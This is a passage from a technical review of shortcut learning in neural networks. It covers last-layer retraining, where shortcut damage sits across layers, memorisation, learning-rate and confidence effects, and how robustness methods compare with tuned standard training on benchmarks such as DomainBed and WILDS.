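| DFR on held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| DFR on training data, with features learned without the rare groups | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

With held-out data, DFR roughly matches group DRO on three of the four datasets, although group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. However, DFR fits its final layer to held-out examples that most other methods use only to choose settings. Average accuracy also falls from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

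The last two rows of the table suggest memorisation. When DFR refits the final layer on examples the network has already trained on, it does much worse on CelebA and CivilComments. Presumably the earlier layers have memorised the conflicting examples, so the new final layer can classify them without using the core feature. In the last row, the earlier layers were trained without the rare groups, so they couldn't memorise them. Worst-group accuracy rises on three datasets and hardly changes on Waterbirds.

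### How much comes from pretraining

All the networks in that table were pretrained on large collections of images or text, so they may have learned the core feature then. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by applying DFR to a network that had never been trained on the target dataset, and to networks that started from random weights.

| Earlier layers | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR |
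|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretrained only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |
| Trained on the dataset from random weights | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, most of the result comes from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found the same with a larger network, ConvNeXt Large. With DFR, it scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. Its pretraining data already had classes for many of the same bird types. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor choice as the main test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

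CelebA supports the claim much better than Waterbirds does. A network trained only on the skewed training set got just 39.8% on the worst group, but its features were good enough to reach 85.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to size, since Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images.

They also trained networks from random weights on simpler images. One set of tasks uses stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half shows a zero or a one, which is the shortcut. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the task. At r = 0.95 and 0.99, refitting the final layer raised worst-group accuracy almost to the level of a network trained without the shortcut.

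To check whether features learned for the shortcut also happened to be useful for the core feature, they trained networks on the top digits alone and refitted the final layer to classify the lower halves. Accuracy was 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Networks trained on whole images did better on all three tasks when r was below 1, so they had learned something about the core feature itself. At r = 1, only the network for sevens and nines clearly did better, at 99%, so the result of Shah and colleagues still stands for cars and trucks at r = 1.

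On a five-class version of Coloured MNIST, a small network trained from random weights gave these results:

| r | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 0.95 | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 0.995 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 77.3 |

Without colour correlation, ERM reached 94.5%. Even at r = 1, where the network did not need the digit's shape to fit the training data, DFR reached 77.3%. Some of this accuracy probably comes from shape information that convolutional layers pass on whether or not training has made use of it. The drop from 92.6% to 80.4% as r rises also suggests that the network learns worse features for the digit when the shortcut is stronger.

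### What a linear probe measures

Refitting the final layer is a form of linear probing, in which researchers fit a linear classifier to a network's internal features to find out what information they contain. A probe can detect a feature that the network represents only weakly. Suppose one number in z is +3 or −3 depending on the background, and another is +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the bird, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A final layer that weights the two numbers equally follows the background every time. A probe fitted to balanced data puts almost no weight on the background and classifies 97.7% of the birds correctly. The bird signal is 30 times smaller, but this doesn't affect the probe because DFR rescales every feature first.

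A high score after refitting therefore shows that enough signal remains for a simple repair, but not that the network learned the core feature as strongly as it would have without the shortcut. As long as some signal remains above the noise, a high score is compatible with the proof that a shortcut can suppress learning of the signal in the XOR task.

The probe is more informative when it compares networks trained in different ways. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to networks trained by ERM, by reweighting and by group DRO. On Waterbirds, refitting the final layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After refitting, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets, including chest X-rays and satellite images, which look little like the pretraining pictures. DFR didn't improve the best group DRO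 models except on the satellite images, where it also adapted the final layer to later years. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO helps mainly by finding better weights for the final layer.

The same seems true of early stopping and weight decay. Early stopping made reweighted and group DRO models much better on the worst group, but had little effect once DFR had refitted the final layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best setting, and the highest after it. This suggests another way to interpret the disputed results on weight decay. The penalty may change how much the final layer uses a shortcut without improving the features beneath it.

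### Doing without group labels

DFR needs someone to label the shortcut in the held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up method that avoids this labeling by refitting the final layer on randomly withheld training examples and giving more weight to those with high loss.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) finds that balancing the held-out data only by class is a strong baseline. It also proposes selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which refits the last layer on selected examples. The best version selects held-out examples on which the trained network disagrees with a copy saved earlier in training. If the network learns the shortcut first, many of these examples probably conflict with the shortcut. SELF comes close to DFR's worst-group accuracy without group labels, and it needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out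 set.

The paper does not establish why refitting on a held-out part of the training data helps, even though that part has the same skew as the rest. Memorisation could again be part of the reason. A network's features fit its training examples unusually well, but the shortcut's errors are still visible on held-out examples, so refitting the final layer on those examples has to take the errors into account.

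### Damage in the earlier layers

If the final layer were the whole problem, refitting it should repair all the damage. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by training different parts of a network on different data. They divided each of four architectures into six blocks, with the final layer as the sixth. For every task they made a clean dataset, in which the shortcut carries no information, and a skewed one. In the stronger of two settings, they made the skewed dataset by replacing each clean picture with its aligned version with probability 127/128, which gives r of about 0.996 for two classes.

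To find out what one group of blocks contributes, they trained two networks side by side. For example, to test the effect of training only the final layer on clean data, they trained the first network on a skewed batch and the second on the clean version of the same batch. The second network kept only the changes to its final layer and copied the other five blocks from the first network after every step. The final layer could therefore adapt to the earlier blocks as they developed, whereas DFR refits it only at the end.

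The table gives their results for ResNet-18. The error rates are averages on clean test data. The last two columns show the share of extra errors that disappears when either the final layer or the set of layers before it is trained on clean data.

| Task and starting point | Error, clean training | Error, skewed training | Removed by a clean final layer | Removed by clean earlier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
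| CIFAR-10 with a digit in the corner, pretrained | 4.3 | 25.3 | 76% | 100% |
| Waterbirds, pretrained | 2.1 | 18.2 | 67% | 100% |
| CelebA, pretrained | 5.9 | 19.4 | 80% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 with a digit in the corner, random weights | 7.0 | 48.4 | 74% | 100% |
| Waterbirds, random weights | 7.1 | 36.7 | 66% | 99% |
| CelebA, random weights | 6.3 | 21.4 | 89% | 96% |

Across all the pretrained architectures, a clean final layer removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors. This substantially supports Kirichenko and colleagues, but some of the extra errors remain. On Waterbirds, the remaining third is about 5 percentage points of error for the pretrained ResNet-18 and about 10 for the one trained from random weights. The earlier blocks had learned less about birds than they would have from clean data. The size of Waterbirds does not fully explain why networks trained from random weights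 do badly on it, since such a network had an error rate of only 7.1% when the backgrounds were random.

The last column is harder to explain on the final-layer view. A final layer trained on skewed data does almost no harm if the earlier blocks were trained on clean data, because those blocks pass it little information about the shortcut. The final layer puts too much weight on the shortcut only because the earlier blocks have made the shortcut easy to use. Training either part on clean data removes most of the damage, so it makes little sense to attribute the damage to just one of them.

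No single block accounted for all the extra errors either. When only the fifth block of a pretrained ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 66% of the extra errors disappeared, but when only that block trained on skewed pictures, it caused 5% of them. The shares for single blocks don't add up to 100%, which shows that the blocks affect one another.

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise the pattern by saying that shallow layers encode the shortcut and deep layers forget the core feature. "Shallow" is relative here. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks contributed most to encoding the corner digit, at about 40% each. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, the fifth block contributed about 60% in every pretrained architecture. They conclude that a remedy aimed at particular layers has to suit the dataset and the architecture.

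If the core feature fades before the final layer, a classifier could still use it from earlier layers. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) select features from every layer, fit a new classifier to them, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Retraining the earlier layers on the small balanced set is less promising. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last residual block as well as the final layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 83.0% on CelebA, presumably because the set is too small to train so many weights.

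### Guiding the intermediate layers

Another way to repair the earlier layers is to guide them during training. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) first looked for signs of the shortcut inside the network. They trained ResNet-18s to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and added an artificial shortcut to the training images, either faint noise across the whole image or a small square. They then attached a linear probe to each layer and measured the probe's confidence as the distance between its output probability and 0.5.

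Networks trained with a shortcut were more confident than a network trained on clean images. When the shortcut was noise, the excess confidence appeared in the earliest layers. When it was squares, the excess became large only in later layers. Noise takes little processing to detect, so this fits the idea that networks pick up more available shortcuts in earlier layers.

Their remedy is knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher trains on a small clean subset, 20% of the images in the main experiments. The student trains on the remaining images, which contain the shortcut, and minimises

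log loss + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities from the student's and the teacher's probes at layer i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree. The sum also includes the final output.

Boland and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut by comparing the share of sick patients the network detected among aligned images with the share it detected among conflicting images. A difference of 1 means the network detected all the sick patients in one group and none in the other. The table shows this difference for chest X-rays at r = 1.

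| Training | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on images with the shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Distillation at the final output only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Distillation at five intermediate layers and the final output | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| No teacher, intermediate probes pushed towards 50% probability | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ERM on clean images | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

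Guiding the intermediate layers clearly works better than guiding only the output, but this doesn't contradict the claim that refitting a final layer is sufficient. Distillation at the output still trains the whole student on skewed images, whereas DFR fits its final layer to balanced ones. The comparison doesn't include a direct test, which would give DFR the same clean images as the teacher. It does include group DRO and Just Train Twice at r = 0.95. Both did far worse than distillation, but neither had a clean subset to learn from, and Boland and colleagues didn't tune them for these data.

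The row without a teacher suggests that limiting confidence inside the network explains much of the reduced reliance on the shortcut. What the teacher learned about the disease still helps with diagnosis. For the square in a fixed position, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.75 with the teacher and 0.68 without it.

The clean subset may not need to be large, since a teacher trained on 56 skin images substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut in a second task. Its purity can matter more, because the student did noticeably worse when noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images, although the randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%. These experiments used convolutional networks and mostly artificial shortcuts, so it is unclear how well the method handles cues that occur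 naturally in hospital data.

Boland and colleagues also tested the ERM networks on clean X-rays, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had tested theirs on birds against grey backgrounds. The network trained with the randomly placed square had an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.75 of a network trained on clean images. The AUC was 0.60 after training with the fixed square and 0.49, no better than guessing, after training with noise. So the network trained with the randomly placed square could still detect the disease without the shortcut, but the one trained with noise could not, though its earlier layers may have held information that its final layer didn't use.

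## Where the explanations conflict and which tests separate them

The five explanations overlap, but they conflict over whether a shortcut stops a network from learning the core feature or only slows it down, why large learning rates help, and whether high confidence causes reliance on the shortcut or merely accompanies it.

### Slowed or stopped

With unlimited data, gradient starvation should only delay learning of the core feature. But if a network memorises the examples that conflict with the shortcut in a fixed training set, it loses the gradient that opposes the shortcut, so it should stop improving on new conflicting examples.

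In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested whether memorisation makes shortcut reliance last. They used a linear task like that of Puli and colleagues, with r at 0.9 and different random noise in each example. Without the noise, the model followed the shortcut at first, then shifted towards the core feature and classified new conflicting examples correctly. With the noise, it memorised the conflicting training examples and kept misclassifying new ones. Only the opportunity to memorise differed, so this is evidence that memorisation can turn a delay in learning the core feature into a lasting failure, at least in a linear model.

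Their theorem is less convincing than their experiment. According to the theorem, as the number of examples n grows, the model ends up following the shortcut on new examples if the shortcut is large enough and the number of noise inputs d is much larger than log n. The condition on d looks too weak, because random noise can push k conflicting examples in the right direction at once only if k is below about 2d. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them conflicting, d must be at least about 50, whereas log n is only about 7.

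The linear task of Puli and colleagues also shows how data size matters. Suppose the shortcut has settled and the core weight is still near zero. The core feature then raises every margin at the rate 2r(1 − r). A conflicting example has a gradient weight of r, and its noise vector has a squared length of about d, so memorisation raises its margin at the rate rd/n. The ratio of the two rates is

(rd/n)/(2r(1 − r)) = d/(2k),

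where k = (1 − r)n is the number of conflicting examples. With 298 noise inputs and 100 conflicting examples, memorisation is about 1.5 times as fast as learning the core feature. With 100 times as much data at the same r, it is about 67 times slower. The number of conflicting examples therefore matters separately from their share.

Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments fit this account, since their networks learned the core feature from fresh examples but often learned it poorly from a fixed set. Longer training doesn't seem to help once the network has fitted a fixed training set. Barsbey and colleagues kept training a ResNet-18 on Coloured MNIST until its loss was below 0.00001, and its test accuracy hardly changed after it had classified every training image correctly, at both low and high learning rates.

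### Evidence of memorisation inside networks

For image networks, the evidence is less direct. Bayat and colleagues estimated the self-influence of each training example in Waterbirds, which is how much the probability of its correct label would fall if the example were missing from the training set. Pictures whose background conflicted with the label had higher scores than those whose background matched it. Memorisation predicts this, but so does scarcity. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, compared with 3,498 landbirds on land, so removing one of the waterbirds takes away more of the evidence about its group.

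In their remedy, memorisation-aware training, two networks each train on a random half of the data and make predictions for the other half. These held-out probabilities are calibrated, and their logarithms are added to the main network's scores during training. If the held-out probability of the correct label is 5%, this lowers the margin by 2.94, and the main network has to raise its own margin by that much to compensate.

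Without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 89.9% on CelebA and 88.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 54.3% and 66.4% for ERM. On CivilComments the gain was about one point. However, the shift gives conflicting examples larger gradient weights whether or not the network would have memorised them, so these gains support the reweighting explanation as much as the memorisation one.

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025, *FairDropout*) looked for the neurons responsible for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. They removed neurons one at a time until the model's prediction for a chosen training picture flipped, picking neurons whose removal had little effect on a random batch of other pictures. Pictures of blond men, the conflicting group, flipped after far fewer removals than other pictures. This may be because they were memorised, but an example with a small margin also flips easily, and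 conflicting examples tend to have smaller margins even without memorisation.

In a second, more informative test, removing the neurons that had flipped the model's prediction on one of these pictures improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. Nanfack and Belilovsky then built a layer that keeps memorisation in separate neurons. A fifth of the layer's neurons are shared by all examples, and each example also uses its own random selection from the rest. At test time, the layer uses only the shared neurons.

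On CelebA, the trained network's worst-group accuracy was about 45% with all its neurons and about 80% with only the shared ones. The shared neurons must therefore have learned a good deal about hair colour, and the other neurons interfered with its use. This also fits the view that networks learn the core feature but don't use it. But the special layer changes training, so an ordinary network may not contain an equally good set of shared neurons.

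The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) zeroes out as many as three channels of a ResNet-50, choosing those with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on a conflicting group and by at most 2.15 points on an aligned one. Across nearly all versions of the experiment, training accuracy on the conflicting groups fell while their test accuracy stayed fairly stable, as expected if the model had memorised those training examples.

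The network had fitted only 47.83% of the landbirds on water and 69.64% of the waterbirds on land before You and colleagues changed anything, so it had memorised at most part of each group. Many of the pictures may also have been close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can flip a prediction. The largest change amounts to about 22 pictures.

You et al. also fine-tuned networks to produce similar features with and without the most important 0.01% of their neurons. With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.77 on CelebA. They acknowledge that the method implicitly gives more weight to difficult examples, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation either.

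A better experiment would keep r and the network fixed and change which examples repeat. One network would train on a fixed set of aligned pictures but see new conflicting pictures at every pass. Another would see new aligned pictures and a fixed set of conflicting ones. If memorising the conflicting examples stops a network from using the core feature, the first network should come to use it and the second should not. The second network would see many more new birds, so it also tests whether more varied data is enough by itself. If neither network uses the core feature even after long training, something other than memorisation must be preventing it.

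### Why large learning rates help

Puli and colleagues say that large learning rates, combined with strong weight decay, reduce reliance on shortcuts by keeping margins small and even. Barsbey and colleagues instead attribute this benefit to the confident mistakes that models make when large steps cause their output scores to grow quickly.

The evidence from Puli and colleagues comes from two ERM runs on CelebA. The run with the larger learning rate and weight decay reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group, about 20 points higher than the other. It performed best after 13 passes through the data, when its training and test losses were around 0.4 on both aligned and conflicting examples. A loss of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 67% for the correct label, so the network was not very confident. In the run with the smaller learning rate, conflicting examples had higher losses than aligned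 ones.

Barsbey and colleagues checked whether large learning rates also brought the losses on aligned and conflicting examples closer together in their own experiments. They divided the average loss on aligned examples by the average loss on conflicting ones, so a value of 1 means equal losses.

| Dataset | Small learning rate | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.0039 | 0.0034 |
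| Double MNIST | 0.0095 | 0.0000074 |

A large learning rate gave better test accuracy on both Coloured MNIST and Double MNIST, but losses were slightly less even on Coloured MNIST and much less even on Double MNIST. This counts against the claim that large learning rates generally work by making losses even.

It is weaker evidence about margins, because the loss ratio depends on the overall size of the scores. For well-fitted examples, log loss is close to exp(−m), where m is the margin, so doubling every margin roughly squares the ratio. On Double MNIST, multiplying every margin by about 2.5 would turn the first figure into the second without changing any predicted label or the relative influence of the two features.

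The training methods also differed. Puli and colleagues tuned weight decay and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on held-out data was highest, and both choices can keep scores small. Barsbey and colleagues mostly did neither, so their scores could grow much larger. The CelebA network was also pretrained, so it may already have had good features for hair. Each explanation could be right for its own kind of training.

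The two explanations make different predictions about a single set of experiments:

| Measurement | If small, even margins help | If confident mistakes help |
|---|---|---|
| Size of scores at large learning rates | Stays small | Grows quickly early in training |
| Margins on conflicting examples before the network gets them right | Slightly negative | Very negative |
| Large learning rate with a penalty on large scores | Benefit remains | Benefit shrinks |
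| Large learning rate early, small one later | Benefit fades as margins grow | Benefit remains |

There is already some evidence on the last prediction. In another set of runs on Coloured MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after 1,000 steps, and networks that started with larger rates still did better. In the runs that continued until the loss was below 0.00001, a typical margin would be at least 11.5, yet test accuracy hardly changed. So the benefit doesn't require small margins at the end of training. It is still unclear whether the margins need to be even.

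To settle the question, researchers would train one network on one dataset at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They would record the margins of aligned and conflicting examples throughout training, on training and held-out data, without stopping early. Because training progresses faster at large learning rates, they should compare runs at equal average training loss as well as at equal numbers of steps.

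The analysis should separate the size of the margins from how uneven they are. One measure of unevenness is

(average aligned margin − average conflicting margin)/(average aligned margin + average conflicting margin).

In the two-number model, this equals a/c, the shortcut's contribution divided by the core feature's. It doesn't change when all the scores grow by the same factor. Measuring it on held-out data would show whether a large learning rate reduces reliance on the shortcut or only changes the size of the scores. On training data, a low value could also come from memorisation.

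### Whether confidence causes the reliance

Puli and colleagues argue that training which keeps increasing the margins favours the shortcut, so limiting confidence should reduce reliance on it. The opposing view is that a network becomes confident because it has found an easy feature, and that its confidence does not cause the reliance.

The confidence of a finished model can't cause its errors. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence after training, divides all the scores by the same positive number, so the class with the highest score stays the same. Suppose a network gives a picture whose shortcut conflicts with its label a score of 6 in favour of the wrong class, which is a confidence of 99.8%. Dividing by 3 reduces this to 88%, but the answer is still wrong. Worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't change, even when the probabilities improve. If confidence contributes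 to the errors, it must do so during training, through the gradients.

Even during training, confidence can change without affecting reliance. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, takes very small steps, and is trained with log loss applied to m/T instead of m. It goes through the same sequence of predicted labels as with ordinary log loss, but its scores are T times as large and training takes T² times as long. This rescaling doesn't change how the gradient divides between aligned and conflicting examples, which is what matters here.

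The best evidence that limiting confidence helps comes from methods that don't change the data. For example, Puli and colleagues used margin-control losses, and Boland and colleagues pushed a network's intermediate predictions towards 50%. But limiting confidence also changes the gradient weights. Once an aligned example passes the target margin, a margin-control loss pushes its margin back down, which directly opposes the shortcut. The improvement could come from the changed gradients, even if high confidence does no harm in itself.

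An experiment could separate the two explanations by matching the gradients. Researchers would train one network with a margin-control loss and record how the gradient weight divides between aligned and conflicting examples at each step. They would train a second network with ordinary log loss, reweighting each group's loss to reproduce that division but letting the scores grow freely. If the second network did equally well on the worst group, the balance of the gradients would explain the benefit. If it relied on the shortcut instead, limiting confidence would have to help in some other way too.

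A model's confidence may not be a reliable sign of whether it relies on shortcuts. In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz studied calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text datasets. They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size.

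The researchers counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the three words or word fragments that most influenced it were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. They concluded that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

Bihani and Rayz's published figures give only mixed support for this. Across the five models, lower calibration error went with a larger share of shortcut-based predictions on three datasets and a smaller share on four. On the remaining dataset, AG News, all five models had the same calibration error to two decimal places. Bihani and Rayz also divide F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by the share of shortcut-based predictions. With that ratio, four datasets show the pattern they describe and three show the opposite.

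The study also defines shortcuts so broadly that they can include the word "awesome" in a positive review, which is good evidence of a positive opinion. And it didn't vary the models' confidence independently of other factors, so it can't show whether confidence causes reliance on shortcuts.

Still, a model can be well calibrated while relying entirely on a shortcut. Suppose a model uses only the background in Waterbirds and gives 95% probability to the class that the background suggests. On new pictures with the same mix, it is right 95% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. If birds and backgrounds are unrelated at test, it is still 95% confident but right only half the time, and the error is 45 percentage points. Measuring calibration separately for each group would reveal the problem without new test data, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points on pictures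 where the bird matches the background and 95 points on pictures where it doesn't.

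## How the remedies compare with tuned standard training on benchmarks

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduced a remedy and tested it on datasets with a known shortcut. Benchmark studies train many methods under the same conditions and test them on other kinds of distribution shift. In the best-known of these studies, no method beat carefully tuned standard training (ERM) by much. But on many benchmarks, using a shortcut doesn't lower a model's score, so a remedy that does poorly on them may still work well against shortcuts.

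### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that evaluates models on domains they weren't trained on. A domain is a set of data collected under particular conditions. In the PACS dataset, for example, a model trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven kinds of object and is then tested on recognising the same kinds in sketches.

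"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared standard training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn for testing and training on the others. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and held-out domain, and ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM used the same network architecture and data augmentation as the alternatives.

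Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. They call this an oracle, because a real user wouldn't have those labels.

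The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets and, in the last two columns, accuracy on Coloured MNIST alone. IRM stands for invariant risk minimisation.

| Selection method | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best alternative | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
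| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No alternative beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever selection method they used. Their ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets. They suspect that this came from a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, so earlier papers may have compared their methods with a weak baseline. (These figures are from the first version of the study. The version published in 2021 revised some of them.)

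DomainBed only partly tests the remedies for shortcuts. The first version had no margin-control losses, generative classifiers or final-layer refitting. It included group DRO, but treated each domain as a group instead of each combination of label and shortcut value. If the shortcut predicts the label well in every training domain, using it still lowers the loss in the domain where the loss is highest.

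### What the average hides

DomainBed uses the version of Coloured MNIST with flipped labels, which has three domains where colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When either of the first two is the test domain, the training data includes the 10% domain, so colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time in training. The network then has to rely on the digits and should score about 73%. When the 10% domain is the test domain, colour predicts the label better than the digits do in training, and a network that relies on colour scores 10% at test.

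The average of 73, 73 and 10 is 52, which is ERM's score in the table. ERM therefore probably relied completely on colour in the one case where colour misleads. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its baseline methods also did badly on the reversed domain and well on the other two.

The same example shows why model selection matters. When the reversed domain is held out for testing, a network that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75% on validation data from the training domains, while one that relies on colour gets 85%. Training-domain validation will therefore select the network that uses the shortcut, even if some of the 20 settings produce one that doesn't.

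This explains why IRM's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2% when its settings were chosen using data from the test domain. If both methods score about 73% on the other two domains, then on the reversed domain IRM scores about 65% and ERM about 30%. IRM can therefore reduce reliance on colour, but finding the right settings required labelled data in which colour was misleading.

IRM's overall average also hides this gain. With test-domain validation, IRM scored 11.7 points higher than ERM on Coloured MNIST but 1.8 points lower on average across the other six datasets, so its overall average was nearly the same as ERM's.

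The reversed domain remains difficult. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 27.2% accuracy for ERM with 5,000 images per training domain, and lower accuracy for IRM. The paper's own method reached 45.2%, 18 points higher than ERM but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Different kinds of shift

WILDS replaced artificial domains with changes that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The results were similar to those on DomainBed. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says the literature suggests that no method consistently beats ERM on either benchmark. *ODP-Bench* (2025) also says that no current algorithm has significantly improved on ERM,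 although it is describing earlier work, not reporting a new comparison.

CivilComments, which is part of WILDS, is an exception when group labels are available. Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing its groups raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over tuned ERM. These groups all appear in the training data, unlike a new hospital.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, studied this kind of change, in which the same groups appear in training and testing but in different proportions. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. Their framework separates the ways in which training data can be skewed. If the input consists of a core feature c and an attribute s, such as the background, Bayes' rule gives

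P(y | c, s) = [P(c | y)/P(c)] × [P(s | y, c)/P(s | c)] × P(y).

The framework treats the first factor as the same in training and testing. The second contains any bias in the attribute, and shortcuts act through it. The third contains any bias in how common each label is. If the core feature determines the label perfectly, the second factor equals 1 for the correct label, which means the shortcut adds no information.

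A remedy can correct one of these factors without correcting another. For example, balancing the classes equalises P(y) but doesn't remove the link between background and bird. Yang and colleagues found that existing algorithms improved worst-group accuracy for some types of shift but not for others. Real datasets often combine several types, so it is hard to predict from one dataset whether a remedy will work on the next. Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures of performance.

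*OoD Bench* (2022) similarly distinguishes two ways that new domains can differ from the training data. In a diversity shift, the test data contain things that the training data don't, such as sketches. In a correlation shift, the same features appear but their relation to the label changes. PACS and VLCS (a combination of four photograph collections) mostly involve diversity shift. A remedy for shortcuts won't necessarily help a network recognise a dog in a line drawing, so failing to beat ERM on these benchmarks is weak evidence about its effect on shortcuts.

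Results from medicine suggest that the remedies' advantage also depends on the strength of the shortcut. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to clinical data and reversed them at test time. Domain-generalisation methods beat ERM significantly only when the shortcut's correlation with the label was extreme and ERM relied on the shortcut so completely that it performed worse than chance. Even then, these methods performed far worse than a model trained without the artificial shortcut.

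Methods that make a network's features similar across domains can fail for different reasons on different datasets. According to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), most of them fail on Coloured MNIST because the features become similar only across the training domains. On Camelyon, a dataset of tissue slides, making the features similar also makes them less useful for slides from a new hospital. The paper suggests keeping a rich set of features and tuning the classifier on top, which is similar to how Kirichenko and colleagues refit the final layer.

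Access to unlabelled test data doesn't by itself stop models from relying on shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gave several methods unlabelled examples from the test domain in Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST, and some did worse than ERM. Methods that match the overall distribution of features can match backgrounds instead of birds. The paper's own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Coloured MNIST, but these gains partly reflect the information in the unlabelled examples, which ERM doesn't use.

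### Benchmarks that don't penalise shortcuts

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested a wide range of models and found that, on many benchmarks, those with higher accuracy on data like the training data also had higher accuracy on shifted data. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shortcuts do serious harm on new data, because the models that fit the training distribution best should then sometimes do worse elsewhere. The relation was strong for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS and weaker for Camelyon.

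Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern reveals a flaw in the benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data. ERM can score highest on such a benchmark without avoiding any shortcut.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time everywhere, and the shortcut is right 95% of the time in training and a share q of the time at test. If a model follows the shortcut on a random share u of examples and the core feature on the rest, its accuracies are

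on data like the training data: 0.90 + 0.05u,

on the test data: 0.90 + (q − 0.90)u.

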